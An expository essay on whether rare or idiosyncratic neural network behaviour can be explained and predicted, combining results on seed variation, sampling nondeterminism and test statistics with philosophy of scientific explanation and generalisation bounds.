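# Can rare or idiosyncratic neural network behaviour be scientifically explained and predicted?

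## What makes a network's behaviour rare or idiosyncratic

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetical steps. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights, which an automatic procedure called training adjusts until the network does well on a set of examples. The resulting networks classify images, translate, write code and hold conversations, but they also do odd things. Some of this odd behaviour is rare, appearing once in a million uses, and some is idiosyncratic, appearing in only one of the networks that the same procedure has produced. Whether science can explain or predict such behaviour is partly a question about neural networks and partly an older question about explanation and chance.

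A failure with a negligible chance on any one query can still happen daily when a language model is widely used. Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while a model in use handles billions every day.

### Training and sampling

Training starts from random weights, so the network's output is noise at first. The developer supplies training data and a loss, a formula that scores the network's performance on an example, with higher numbers for worse performance. Language models continue text, so their training data are documents cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.001 gives a loss of 6.9.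 The training program takes a batch of examples, calculates which way to move each weight to lower the loss, moves all the weights a little, and goes on to the next batch. The models in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) went through 143,000 such steps, each on 1,024 stretches of text. Chatbot developers add further training stages that reward answers with the qualities they want.

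Chance enters this procedure mainly through the initial weights and the order of the data. A random number generator sets both, and its output depends on a number called the seed. Changing the seed leads to different final weights, even with the same data, loss, network design and settings. Van der Wal and colleagues trained networks of five sizes, using ten seeds for each size. Average scores on multiple-choice tests were mostly similar across seeds, but individual answers varied more. Agreement between the networks' answers was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The largest network had 410 million weights, which is small compared with commercial systems, so the 0.5 figure may not apply to them.

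A trained language model produces text one token at a time. Given a prompt, it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a program converts the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. The program then draws one token at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the top-scoring token, so in theory the output is deterministic.

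The blog post *What does a language model model?* explains that the loss only trains a language model to predict the probability of a token given the text before it. These probabilities can give the chance of a certain answer to a certain question, but not how often users will type that question, which depends on the users.

### Three senses of "unusual"

No seahorse emoji exists, yet in 2025 GPT-5, Claude and other models responded as if it did when asked for one, according to an analysis by Theia Vogel that *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* quotes. This mistake is rare across inputs because few people ever ask a chatbot for a seahorse emoji, but it is not improbable when someone does.

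Behaviour can also be rare across repeated samples from one input. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which a large open model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The answers should have been identical, but they matched only for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". In total, the model produced 80 different answers.

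The kind of variation seen in the Queens example also affects more important decisions, such as whether a model refuses a harmful request. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five sampling seeds. (The seed affects only which tokens are drawn, not the model's weights.) Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got a mixture of refusal, partial help and compliance. Some of this variation is measurement error, because another language model labelled the responses and its labels were also inconsistent. At a temperature of zero, at least 9 of one model's 81 changes of verdict came from the labelling alone. Still, if a model refuses a request 19 times in 20, it will look safe in most tests that try the request only once.

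In the remaining sense, behaviour is idiosyncratic when one trained network has it and others trained with the same recipe do not. Among the fifty PolyPythias networks, van der Wal and colleagues found two outliers, both of the largest size. Their accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size, and they were the only two whose loss had suddenly jumped during training. Eight other networks of that size, trained with the same recipe but different seeds, were normal.

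People often use "idiosyncratic" more loosely, to describe the recognisable style of a commercial model. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a classifier trained to identify which model wrote a text was right 59.8% of the time even among four sizes of a single family, Qwen-2.5, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. But models of different sizes come from different training recipes, and their styles might well return if they were retrained. So might ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins, which OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces to a reward used in training. Only retraining with a new seed can show whether a habit comes from the recipe or is specific to one network.

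A habit that appears in, say, every tenth answer from one network and never in other networks is idiosyncratic but not rare. The seahorse mistake is rare but widely shared. Repeating a prompt reveals variation across samples, and changing the prompt reveals variation across inputs. Finding out whether another network would do the same requires retraining, which researchers often skip because it is expensive. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) acknowledges that the project had been comparing training recipes on the untested assumption that running the same recipe twice would give the same score. When the project varied only the seed, the spread between runs was roughly double the error bar researchers usually quote for such comparisons.

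These senses are distinct but probably not independent. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models that differed only in seed. The models came to agree sooner and more reliably on frequent tokens than on infrequent ones. This suggests that networks trained with the same recipe differ most where they had the least training data. But the result is an average over many words, so it does not establish that any particular rare failure will be idiosyncratic.

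The overall rate of a behaviour depends on both the inputs and the sampling of outputs. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a single sampled output shows a given behaviour. If p(x) is this probability for a query x, and the input distribution D(x) gives the share of all queries that are x, then the overall rate is the sum of D(x) · p(x) over all queries. A rate of one in a million may mean that every query fails once in a million samples, or that one query in a million fails every time. Repeating an ordinary prompt several million times will probably reveal the failure in the first case but never in the second. Trying many different prompts once each is equally likely to reveal it in both cases, so this test cannot tell them apart.

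### Four questions about one oddity

"An explanation" of an unusual output can mean any of several things, and the Feynman answers show how different these can be.

Thinking Machines has a good explanation for the eight answers that began differently. A server processes many users' requests together in batches. The size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round as they go, a different order gives slightly different totals. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher. When the company's engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that the order no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers came out the same, which is strong evidence that the changing order had caused the differences.

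Neither rounding nor anything else about the server explains why the model gave "Queens" and "New York City" almost equal probability at that point in the sentence. The near-tie comes from the model's weights, which were shaped by the training texts and the training process.

Eight in a thousand is a fair estimate of how often the behaviour will occur for that prompt on that server, with the traffic it had during the test. With different traffic, the batches would differ and the rate might too. We can make this estimate by counting, without a theory of the cause, but if we know the cause, we can see that the rate may not hold under other conditions.

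Here the prompt never changed, so predicting the next occurrence means predicting which request will get the unusual answer. That would require knowing what everyone else was about to send to the server. The seahorse failure is much easier to predict. It will most likely happen the next time someone asks for the emoji, and anyone can predict this without knowing why the models go wrong. Vogel suggested that they may go wrong because many people believe the emoji exists and that belief is in the training data, or because the models generalise from the many sea creatures that do have an emoji. Knowing which explanation is right would not help predict how many people will ask.

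Answering one question may not help answer another, though it can. For example, knowing what causes a behaviour can suggest which inputs to test. A claim that a behaviour is "explained" or "unpredictable" means little unless it is clear which question the claim is about.

### What a clean test can establish

The simplest evidence about how often a network fails is a test with no failures. Suppose that each of n independent trials fails with probability p. The chance of seeing no failures is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p consistent with this result at the conventional 95% level makes that chance equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember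 it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero, and described it as a good approximation for more than 30 patients.

If a language model gets through 10,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/10,000, or 0.0003. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot exclude a rate of 0.0003, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion queries. A behaviour with a true rate of one in a million has a 99% chance of not appearing in 10,000 trials, since (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.99, yet it would occur about a thousand times in a billion queries. Lowering the upper limit to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

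*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to published safety tests and finds that they are still adequate for common failures. If a model passes 299 prompts without failing, a failure rate of 1% is implausible. Passing all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set, puts an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate. But a model that fails once in 1,000 requests would have a 59% chance of passing them all.

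The rule also applies to idiosyncratic behaviour if each retrained network counts as a trial. The number of trials is then so small that the rule is a poor approximation. The exact limit, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for small groups of patients, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If a researcher retrains a model ten times and a quirk never appears, up to 26% of all networks trained the same way could still have it.

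The upper limit assumes independent trials, but tests of language models tend to violate that assumption. Many test prompts are variations on a few templates, and a model that handles one variation will probably handle similar ones. Kaur's correction divides the number of trials, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family of related prompts and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so our 10,000 trials count as about 2,900 and the upper limit rises from 0.0003 to roughly 0.001. Kaur calls this kind of substitution a first-order heuristic. Repeated samples raise a similar difficulty. Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model gives 4 failing prompts out of 328, with five answers sampled for each. We can calculate the failure rate per prompt from those numbers, but not the rate per answer,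 which is closer to what users experience.

The rule also assumes that the test draws its inputs from the same distribution as actual use, and running more trials cannot remove this assumption. If a model fails only on a kind of query that users often send but the test almost never includes, the test will find no failures, however high the failure rate in use. The limit it gives applies only to inputs like the test's own. Kaur measured the gap between test inputs and real use for two common safety benchmarks by scoring textual similarity. Prompts within the benchmarks scored about 0.18 against one another and under 0.06 against 9,089 queries from real users. As Kaur grants, ordinary users are not attackers. The benchmarks may resemble real attacks more closely, but no large public collection of such attacks exists to check. Jones and colleagues make the assumption explicit in their method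 by setting the two distributions equal. They add that a developer can bring the distributions closer with queries from a trial release, though those queries won't reflect later changes in how people use the model.

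## Can science explain what is improbable or true of only one system?

Knowing how often a network fails does not tell us why it fails, and an old argument suggests that rare failures may have no explanation. Aristotle argues in *Metaphysics* that there is no science of the accidental, because science studies only what is so always and of necessity, or for the most part. The accidental is whatever happens but fits neither description, such as cold weather in the hottest part of summer.

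Part of Aristotle's argument is that accidental things cannot have causes of the same kind as regular ones, because everything would then be necessary. If C exists of necessity, B follows from C, and A follows from B, then A exists of necessity too. This conclusion is acceptable for a neural network. With the weights, the input and the order of the arithmetic fixed, and the temperature at zero, each step does follow from the one before, for odd outputs as much as for ordinary ones. Aristotle also traced the accidental to the existence of things that hold only for the most part. This suits networks better, because an answer is odd only in comparison with the usual answers.

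A cold day in midsummer is improbable, and it also fits no general rule. A network's behaviour can have one of these properties without the other, and each raises its own problem. A rare answer is improbable, while a habit that only one network has seems to teach us nothing about networks in general, even if it appears often. Philosophers have mostly debated the two problems separately.

### Must an explanation make its event probable?

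Modern discussion of the first problem starts with Carl Hempel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes his work in detail. Hempel thought of an explanation as a kind of argument. In his deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"), the premises must be true, must logically entail the event being explained, and must include at least one law of nature that the argument needs. For example, Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and the present position and velocity of Mars entail where Mars will be next year, and so explain why it will be there.

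Some laws give only probabilities. Hempel proposed the inductive-statistical model for explanations that use such laws. In this model, the law and the facts of the case must make the event highly probable. If most people who take penicillin for a streptococcus infection recover, then taking penicillin explains why a patient named Jones recovered. If fewer than half recover, taking it does not explain his recovery. The idea behind both models is that we understand an event when laws show that it was to be expected.

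By this standard, we can explain a language model's usual answer to a prompt but not its one-in-a-thousand answer. But the probability of an event depends on how we describe the case. *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation* (Railton, 1978) gives the example of infectious mononucleosis, which makes the lymph glands swell in 99% of patients. If Jones catches it and his glands stay normal, Hempel has no explanation. But if Jones has had the disease before without swelling, and such patients have a 90% chance of no swelling the next time, normal glands are the expected outcome. Hempel therefore required people to use the narrowest relevant class they knew of, but this means that an explanation may no longer hold once someone learns a new fact about the patient.

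The seahorse mistake also becomes likely once we know that the user asked for the emoji. Behaviour that is rare only across inputs can therefore meet even Hempel's requirement of high probability. But if a behaviour is rare across repeated samples from one prompt, its probability is still small after we have specified the prompt completely, so it cannot meet that requirement.

Michael Scriven attacked the high-probability requirement in 1959 with the example of paresis, a late complication of syphilis. In the usual telling, about a quarter of people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, and nobody else does. If Jones has paresis, his untreated syphilis surely explains why, even though his chance of developing it was only about one in four.

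Richard Jeffrey drew a more general conclusion in 1969. He argued that when a process is random, the explanation is the same whatever the outcome, namely that the process is random and follows a certain law. He made an exception for outcomes so probable that we can reason as if they were certain, and for those he accepted Hempel's model. Railton saw no reason for the exception. A random wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and 1 black one will usually halt on red, and it would be strange if we could explain red but not black. Hempel's position is stranger still. On his model, we could explain why the wheel halted on red but not why it halted at any particular red stop, even though it can't halt on red without halting at one of them.

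Wesley Salmon proposed what information an explanation should contain if it is not an argument. In his statistical relevance model, a factor C is relevant to an outcome B within a population A if P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A). To explain why a patient recovered quickly, we divide patients into classes by relevant factors (whether they took penicillin, whether their strain resists it) until no further division changes the probability of quick recovery. We then report the probability in each class and the class to which this patient belongs. The probability can be low. If half of all patients recover quickly but only a tenth of untreated patients with a resistant strain do, Salmon would still cite that one-in-ten probability to explain why one of these untreated patients recovered quickly. He accepted that the same information would equally explain why another such patient did not recover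 quickly.

Salmon's procedure fits language models well. It groups queries that have the same elicitation probability, p(x), and once we know p(x), no other fact about the query changes the chance of failure. The weakness of Salmon's model is that statistical relevance does not determine what causes what. If B causes both A and C, the pattern of correlations is the same as if A causes B and B causes C. A list of words that tend to accompany a failure could therefore meet Salmon's criteria without including any of the failure's causes.

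Railton's own model includes the process that produces the outcome. His example is an atom of uranium-238 emitting an alpha particle. Such atoms last 6.5 billion years on average, so the chance that a given one decays this year is about 1.5 in ten billion. In classical physics the particle could never get out, because its energy is about 4.2 million electronvolts and the barrier around the nucleus is 24.2 million. Quantum mechanics gives it a small probability of getting through. Railton first derives from this theory a law that every such atom has probability 1 − exp(−λt) of decaying in a time t, where λ is a constant for uranium-238. He then applies the law to this atom and adds that it did decay. The explanation shows that there was a small physical possibility of decay, where it came from, and that it was realised. Railton does not claim that the decay had to happen or that anyone should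 have expected it.

Railton restricted this model to truly random processes, writing that "if something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance." That makes it hard to apply to language models, because the random numbers that select tokens normally come from a deterministic algorithm started from a seed. If the seed and the arithmetic are fixed, the text is the same every time. Other philosophers think Railton's restriction is too strict. *Chance, Indeterminacy, and Explanation* (Emery, 2012) argues against the common view that chances exist only where the fundamental laws are indeterministic, and *Probability in Deterministic Physics* (2009) argues for objective probabilities within deterministic theories.

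For sampled text, though, the probability is a number inside the machine that helps to determine the output, not only a summary of our ignorance. Suppose a model gives the usual token a probability of 0.992 and an odd one 0.008. The sampling program draws a number between 0 and 1, and outputs the usual token if the number is below 0.992 and the odd token otherwise. A draw of 0.995 produces the odd token. If the odd token's probability had been 0.004, the boundary would have been at 0.996, and the same draw would have produced the usual token. The 99% in the swelling example, by contrast, might only describe a population in which a hidden condition decides every case.

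### Do large probabilities explain better?

Even if improbable events can be explained, their explanations might be worse than those of probable events. Mellor (1976), in *Probable Explanation*, accepts most criticisms of Hempel but still holds that an explanation must make its event probable. Strevens (2000), in *Do Large Probabilities Explain Better?*, defends the milder position that low probabilities explain but high ones explain better. He bases it on past and present practice in statistical physics.

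A coin example shows why someone might agree with Strevens. Suppose our hypothesis is that a coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads. Heads would seem to support the hypothesis a little, and tails would seem to count against it. But if the hypothesis would explain tails just as well as heads, and explaining an outcome is a reason to believe a hypothesis, then tails should support it as much as heads does, which is absurd. Elliott (2021), in *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism*, notes that the debate over Strevens's position depends heavily on this sort of reasoning, in which we judge a hypothesis by how well it would explain the evidence if it were true.

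The argument has a weak premise, because we can test a claim about a coin by tossing it many times and comparing the results with the claimed probability, without asking whether the claim explains each toss. *A Defense of Low-Probability Scientific Explanations* (Clatterbuck, 2020) replies to Strevens with cases from biology in which scientists favoured theories that gave outcomes their correct probabilities, whether or not these were high. This seems the better standard for networks too. If a failure happens once in a million samples, a theory that gives it that probability succeeds, and we would gain nothing by preferring a theory that made the failure look likely.

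Woodward (2025), in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, rejects both sides. He argues that quantum mechanics explains why an atom has a certain probability of decaying, but not why a particular atom decayed, however high or low the probability was. For Woodward, an explanation must show how things would have been different under other conditions. The equations of quantum mechanics show how a particle's chance of crossing a barrier changes with the particle's energy and the barrier's height, so they explain that probability. They don't explain a single decay, because a different probability would not have settled whether the atom decayed.

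Woodward still thinks syphilis explains Jones's paresis. The fact that Jones would not have had paresis without syphilis is enough to explain it, so the probability of 0.25 adds nothing. It also follows that syphilis does not explain why another patient, Smith, escaped paresis, although that was the more probable outcome. Salmon has to say that syphilis explains both outcomes equally well, which is hard to believe. Woodward adds that if another condition could also cause paresis, and Jones had both that condition and syphilis, we could not tell whether syphilis caused his paresis.

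Suppose a language model gives a harmful answer in a quarter of samples when the prompt contains a certain phrase, and never otherwise. The phrase then explains each harmful answer. If the model sometimes gives harmful answers without the phrase too, any single one is ambiguous, as Jones's paresis was. But unlike Jones's doctor, we can delete the phrase and run the model again with the same random draws. This doesn't isolate the phrase perfectly, since deleting it changes the probabilities of all the later tokens, but it shows what the program would have produced without it.

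Much of this disagreement matters less for networks than it may seem, because all these philosophers can accept that science may explain why a prompt has a small chance of producing an odd answer. Even Hempel allowed that one statistical regularity can be explained by deducing it from a more general one. The philosophers disagree about whether explaining the chance also explains the odd answer itself when it occurs. Woodward calls the claim that it does so an idle wheel, because it makes no difference to how we assess a theory. A developer who finds an alarming answer will mostly want to know why its probability is 0.008 rather than 0.00001 and what would reduce it, and both questions can be answered even though the alarming answer is improbable.

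### When only one system does it

In an 1894 lecture, the German philosopher Wilhelm Windelband introduced the terms used to discuss the second problem. He called inquiry nomothetic if it seeks general laws, as physics does, and idiographic if it seeks to describe something particular and unrepeated, as history does. He meant this as a difference in aims, so the same object could be studied in both ways. For example, a researcher could use the same training logs to find out what fifty retrained networks share, which is nomothetic, or to investigate why the loss of one of them suddenly jumped, which is idiographic.

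James Bogen and James Woodward argued in 1988 that scientific theories explain phenomena, not data. If we measure the temperature of melting lead many times, the readings vary because of the thermometer, impurities in the sample and the person taking the reading. The theory explains the melting point of lead, for which the readings are evidence, but not each reading. Similarly, one strange answer in a log is only a piece of data. It may come from a mislabelled response, as some of the changes of verdict in Larsen's refusal tests did, or from a rounding difference on a busy server. It may also be an artefact of how networks process data, as the philosopher Cameron Buckner has suggested of some network errors. A network's stable tendency to give such answers under known conditions is a phenomenon, even if no other network has it.

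Hempel's requirement that an explanation include a law looks harder to meet. He contrasted "all gases expand when heated under constant pressure", which is a law, with "all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald", which is at best true by accident and doesn't explain why any member is bald. "This network switches to French after a certain word" seems closer to the statement about the school board than to a law.

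Biology has faced the same difficulty. Mendel's law of segregation states that each of an organism's two copies of a gene has a 0.5 probability of ending up in a given egg or sperm cell. Biologists rely on this law constantly, but it has exceptions, such as genes that get into more than half of the cells. John Beatty argued in 1995 that such rules are not laws of nature, because they are products of evolution that could have turned out differently and may yet change. The regularities in a trained network's behaviour similarly depend on its training. But we can retrain a network with another seed to see which regularities recur, whereas nobody can rerun the history of life.

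Philosophers responded to such cases either by relaxing the idea of a law or by dropping the requirement that explanations cite laws. Sandra Mitchell argued in 1997 that lawfulness comes in degrees. In her view, all laws depend on conditions, and some of those conditions are more stable than others, so Mendel's law can still count as a law. Woodward thought such rules meet too few of the usual criteria to be laws but can still be used in explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is hard to judge between these views without an agreed account of what a law is. We may not need to choose here, since Mitchell and Woodward agree that a rule with a narrow scope can be used to explain something.

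Woodward replaced lawfulness with invariance under intervention. An intervention on X is a change to X that affects an outcome E only through X. A rule connecting X with E is invariant if it continues to hold when someone intervenes on X, at least over some range. For example, within limits, the force a particular spring exerts is k times the distance we stretch it, where k may be unique to that spring. If we stretch the spring much too far, it deforms and the rule fails. Within its range, though, we can use the rule to work out what the force would be if we stretched the spring by a different amount, and so the rule explains why the force is what it is.

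The same test works on a single network. Suppose that one network out of ten trained from the same recipe tends to switch to French when a prompt contains a certain surname. We can add the surname to some prompts and remove it from others, leaving everything else unchanged. If the French comes and goes with the surname, the rule is invariant over those prompts and supports an explanation of each switch. If it doesn't, the surname was probably only a symptom of something else in the prompts, as a falling barometer is a symptom of the low pressure that brings bad weather. It would be useful to test the other nine networks to see how widely the rule holds, but the rule can explain this network's answers whatever the result.

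A rule may still leave unexplained how the surname leads to French. Railton made the same complaint about explanations of the weather. Citing falling pressure explains a storm better than citing the barometer, but the explanation is incomplete without an account of how falling pressure brings on the storm. Philosophers of biology call what is missing a mechanism, meaning the parts of a system and how they interact to produce the behaviour. They usually have in mind mechanisms that work repeatedly and in many organisms, such as the one by which nerve cells fire.

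In 2010 Stuart Glennan extended the idea to what he called ephemeral mechanisms, whose parts come together by chance and do not stay together. His example is the death of the critic Roland Barthes, who was struck by a laundry van in a Paris street. The arrangement was unique and lasted only seconds, and no law connects being a critic with being hit by a laundry van. We can still explain the death because the van and Barthes's body behaved and interacted as vans and bodies generally do.

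A training run resembles an ephemeral mechanism in that the initial weights and the order of the data come together by chance, and an unusual coincidence between them might give one network a behaviour that the others lack. But the weights of the finished network stay together, and anyone who has them can make exact copies and run thousands of experiments on what is in effect the same individual. A historian cannot repeat what happened to Barthes in this way. A unique network is therefore much easier to explain than a unique historical event, and Windelband's contrast between the unrepeated and the lawful does not fit it well.

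Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, describes "minimal model" explanations, which leave out the details that distinguish one system from another. For example, many nerve cells with very different molecular make-up respond in the same way to an increasing input current, and a single abstract model accounts for all of them by leaving out the molecular details. Such a theory could explain what fifty retrained networks have in common, but it is much less likely to explain what only one of them does, because the cause may well lie in the details it leaves out.

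### Does running a network explain its output?

We can derive any output of a network, however rare or peculiar, by running the network on its input, provided that we have its weights, the program always chooses the top-scoring token, and the hardware always adds numbers in the same order. It is debatable whether such a derivation explains anything.

A toy network with three input units illustrates the question. Each unit is 1 if a particular feature is present and 0 if not. The network adds the three values, subtracts 2, and replaces any negative result with 0 to get h. Its score is 1 − 3h, and it accepts the input if the score is positive. With two features or fewer, h is 0 and the score is 1, so the network accepts. With all three, h is 1 and the score is −2, so it rejects. If each feature is present in one input in a hundred, independently of the others, the network rejects one input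 in a million.

Suppose we explain why the network rejected a certain input by giving the calculation: 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1, so h = 1, and 1 − 3 = −2, which is not positive. Hempel would have had few objections to this explanation, because its premises are true and entail the outcome. The generalization "any network with these weights rejects this input" can serve as the law of nature, because it holds without exception for every copy that anyone could make, whereas the members of the school board all just happen to be bald.

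The calculation also avoids the best-known counterexamples to Hempel's model. We can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain the height, because the pole causes the shadow. A run of a network follows the causal order, from the input through the steps that produced the output. It can also pass Woodward's test, because we can change a feature or a weight, run the network again, and find out exactly what would have happened.

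The derivation for a real model would take billions of steps, where the toy model's takes three, and no one could follow them all. Thompson gives a reason not to reject the derivation on that ground alone. She argues that if aliens sent us a true explanation that nobody on Earth could understand, it would still be true.

On the other side, Thompson points out that networks are completely transparent in the sense that we can read every weight and intermediate result, yet researchers feel there is more to know. If running a network were enough to explain its behaviour, there would be nothing left to explain after the first run. Thompson also discusses a stricter demand from the neuroscientists Lillicrap and Kording, who hold that we understand a network only if we can compress what we know about it into something a person can take in, such as a textbook.

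A more specific objection comes from another counterexample to Hempel, about a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. No man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, so it follows that he will not, but the pills have nothing to do with it. Salmon concluded that irrelevant facts do not invalidate an argument but do spoil an explanation. A full run of a large network contains a great many irrelevant facts, because it uses every weight, including any that could have had quite different values without affecting the odd answer. Nothing in the calculation separates these weights from the few that mattered.

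The calculation also has the same form for every output, so we would give the same kind of answer if someone asked why the network accepted an ordinary input. But a person who asks about a rare rejection generally wants to know why this input was rejected when nearly all others are accepted, and a single run contains no comparison. More runs would provide one, but someone has to choose which ones to do and notice what they have in common, and that is most of the work of explaining.

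The reasonable verdict is that a run explains the output in a thin sense and leaves its oddity unexplained.

Even a thin explanation is useful because it establishes that the output came from the weights and the input rather than from a hardware fault. A better explanation would add contrasts, interventions and compression.

In the toy network, the useful contrast is between an input with all three features, which the network rejects, and one with only two, which it accepts. The third feature therefore made the difference. With a language model, a researcher could look for two prompts that are as similar as possible, only one of which gets the odd answer. The choice of contrast matters because "why French and not English?" and "why French after this surname and not that one?" may have different answers.

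Intervening inside a network shows which parts its behaviour depends on. If we hold h at 0 while presenting all three features, the toy network accepts, so the rejection depends on h. Observing a run without intervening shows that h was 1, but not that the outcome would have changed if h had been 0. The result of the intervention is just as informative if no other network has anything like h.

Compression replaces many runs with a short description that covers them. For the toy network, "it accepts unless all three features are present" replaces eight separate calculations. It also lets us calculate the rejection rate as 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, without running a million trials. This calculation is a very simple mechanistic estimate.

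Compression is especially risky when the behaviour to be explained is rare. The description "It always accepts" is shorter still and correct for 999,999 inputs in a million, so it is nearly perfect by any average measure of accuracy, but it omits the only behaviour we wanted to explain. Thompson warns more generally that a preference for simple theories can lead away from the truth when the truth is complicated. A researcher with a short account of a network therefore has to check it on the inputs that produce the rare behaviour, because a good score on ordinary inputs is almost no evidence of how well the account fits those.

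## What generalisation bounds say about rare cases

A network that fails on one input in a million has almost perfect average accuracy, just as "it always accepts" was an almost perfect description of the toy network. Learning theory, the mathematical study of when a model trained on some examples will do well on others, mostly deals with such averages. Its best-known results are generalisation bounds, theorems that give an upper limit on how much a model's average error on new data can exceed its error on the training data.

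### How a bound works

Suppose we train a network to classify images. Its training error is the share of the n training images that it gets wrong, and its true error is the probability that it gets a new image wrong. The simplest bound assumes that all these images come independently from one distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

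Here H is the hypothesis class, the set of all networks that training could have produced, and |H| is the number of networks in it. The bound can fail if the training images are very unrepresentative, and δ, typically 0.05, limits the chance of that. This probability is about the draw of the training set, so δ = 0.05 does not mean that the network is safe on 95% of inputs.

The proof has two steps. The first covers a single network that someone chose before seeing the data. Its training error is an average of n independent results, each 0 or 1, like the share of heads in n coin tosses. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that such an average falls more than ε below its true value is at most exp(−2nε²). This doesn't directly apply to a trained network, because training selected it for doing well on these very images, so the second step covers every network in H at once. By the union bound,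 the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the chance that any network in H has a gap larger than ε is at most |H| · exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the square root above. Theorists call a guarantee that covers the whole class in this way uniform convergence.

For a network with a million weights of 32 bits each, |H| is 2^32,000,000, so ln|H| is about 22 million. With 50,000 training images, the square root is about 15. No error rate can exceed 1, so this bound is "vacuous", meaning it rules out no possible error rate. But suppose we can compress the trained network into a 10,000-bit file, in a format we fixed in advance. There are only 2^10,000 such files, so ln|H| falls to about 6,900 and the square root to about 0.26. If the training error is 2%, the true error is at most about 28%.

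More flexible bounds replace ln|H| with ln(1/P(h)). P is a "prior", which gives each possible network h a share of a total weight of 1 before anyone sees the data. If all the shares are equal, ln(1/P(h)) equals ln|H|. Giving larger shares to networks with short files tightens the bound for those networks without excluding any others.

### Networks that can fit random labels

Compression became important to the theory partly because of an experiment that Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues published in 2017. As Wilson (2025) recounts in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, they showed that image classifiers could fit training images with random labels, although the same kind of network generalised well with real labels.

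Random labels follow no rule, so if there are ten classes, any network will get about 90% of new labels wrong. A network can therefore have a training error of 0 and a true error of 0.9. A bound that depends only on H and n has to allow for this gap even when the labels are real, because H and n are the same in both cases. Zhang and colleagues proposed testing any measure meant to explain generalisation by checking whether it differs between real and random labels. Older measures of a class's flexibility fail this test.

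In the same year, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy calculated bounds that pass it. They used PAC-Bayes (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which covers a distribution Q of networks instead of a single one. The complexity term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and the prior P, which measures how much Q differs from P. If many similar settings of the weights work equally well, we don't have to specify one exactly, so the description takes fewer bits. For networks trained on images of handwritten digits, the bound was informative when the labels were real and vacuous when they were noisy.

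*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) cites Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter (2019) for the point that uniform convergence is impossible across a class of networks that can fit noise. Nagarajan and Kolter also constructed cases in which it fails even if H contains only the networks that training would find. In these cases the network has a very low true error, but for almost any training set there is another, equally typical set of examples that the network gets entirely wrong. A uniform bound has to allow for that other set, so it stays close to 1.

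Wilson argues that none of this makes deep learning mysterious. He compares a network to a polynomial with powers up to x^150 and a penalty that grows with the power. If the data lie on a straight line, the fitted polynomial will be a straight line, because the penalty discourages high powers, but this kind of polynomial can also fit pure noise exactly. In his view, large networks are similarly flexible and also tend towards simple solutions, for which bounds based on compression are tighter. He cites one such bound that limits the error of a network with millions of weights to 16.6% on a standard set of photographs. He grants that it is an open question why larger networks seem to tend more strongly towards simple solutions.

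### Bounds for language models

Generalisation bounds were harder to obtain for language models, because tokens are not independent and the loss, −ln p for a token the model gives probability p, has no upper limit. Lotfi and colleagues dealt with the first problem by counting each document as one example. For the second, they replaced each probability p with (1 − α)p + α/V, where V is the size of the vocabulary and α is a small number. No token's probability can then fall below α/V, so the loss has a maximum. They also trained the model in a heavily compressed form. This gave the first informative bound for a language model, though it was barely informative. It limited the error in guessing the next token to 96.41%, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. The compressed model also often wrote ungrammatical text.

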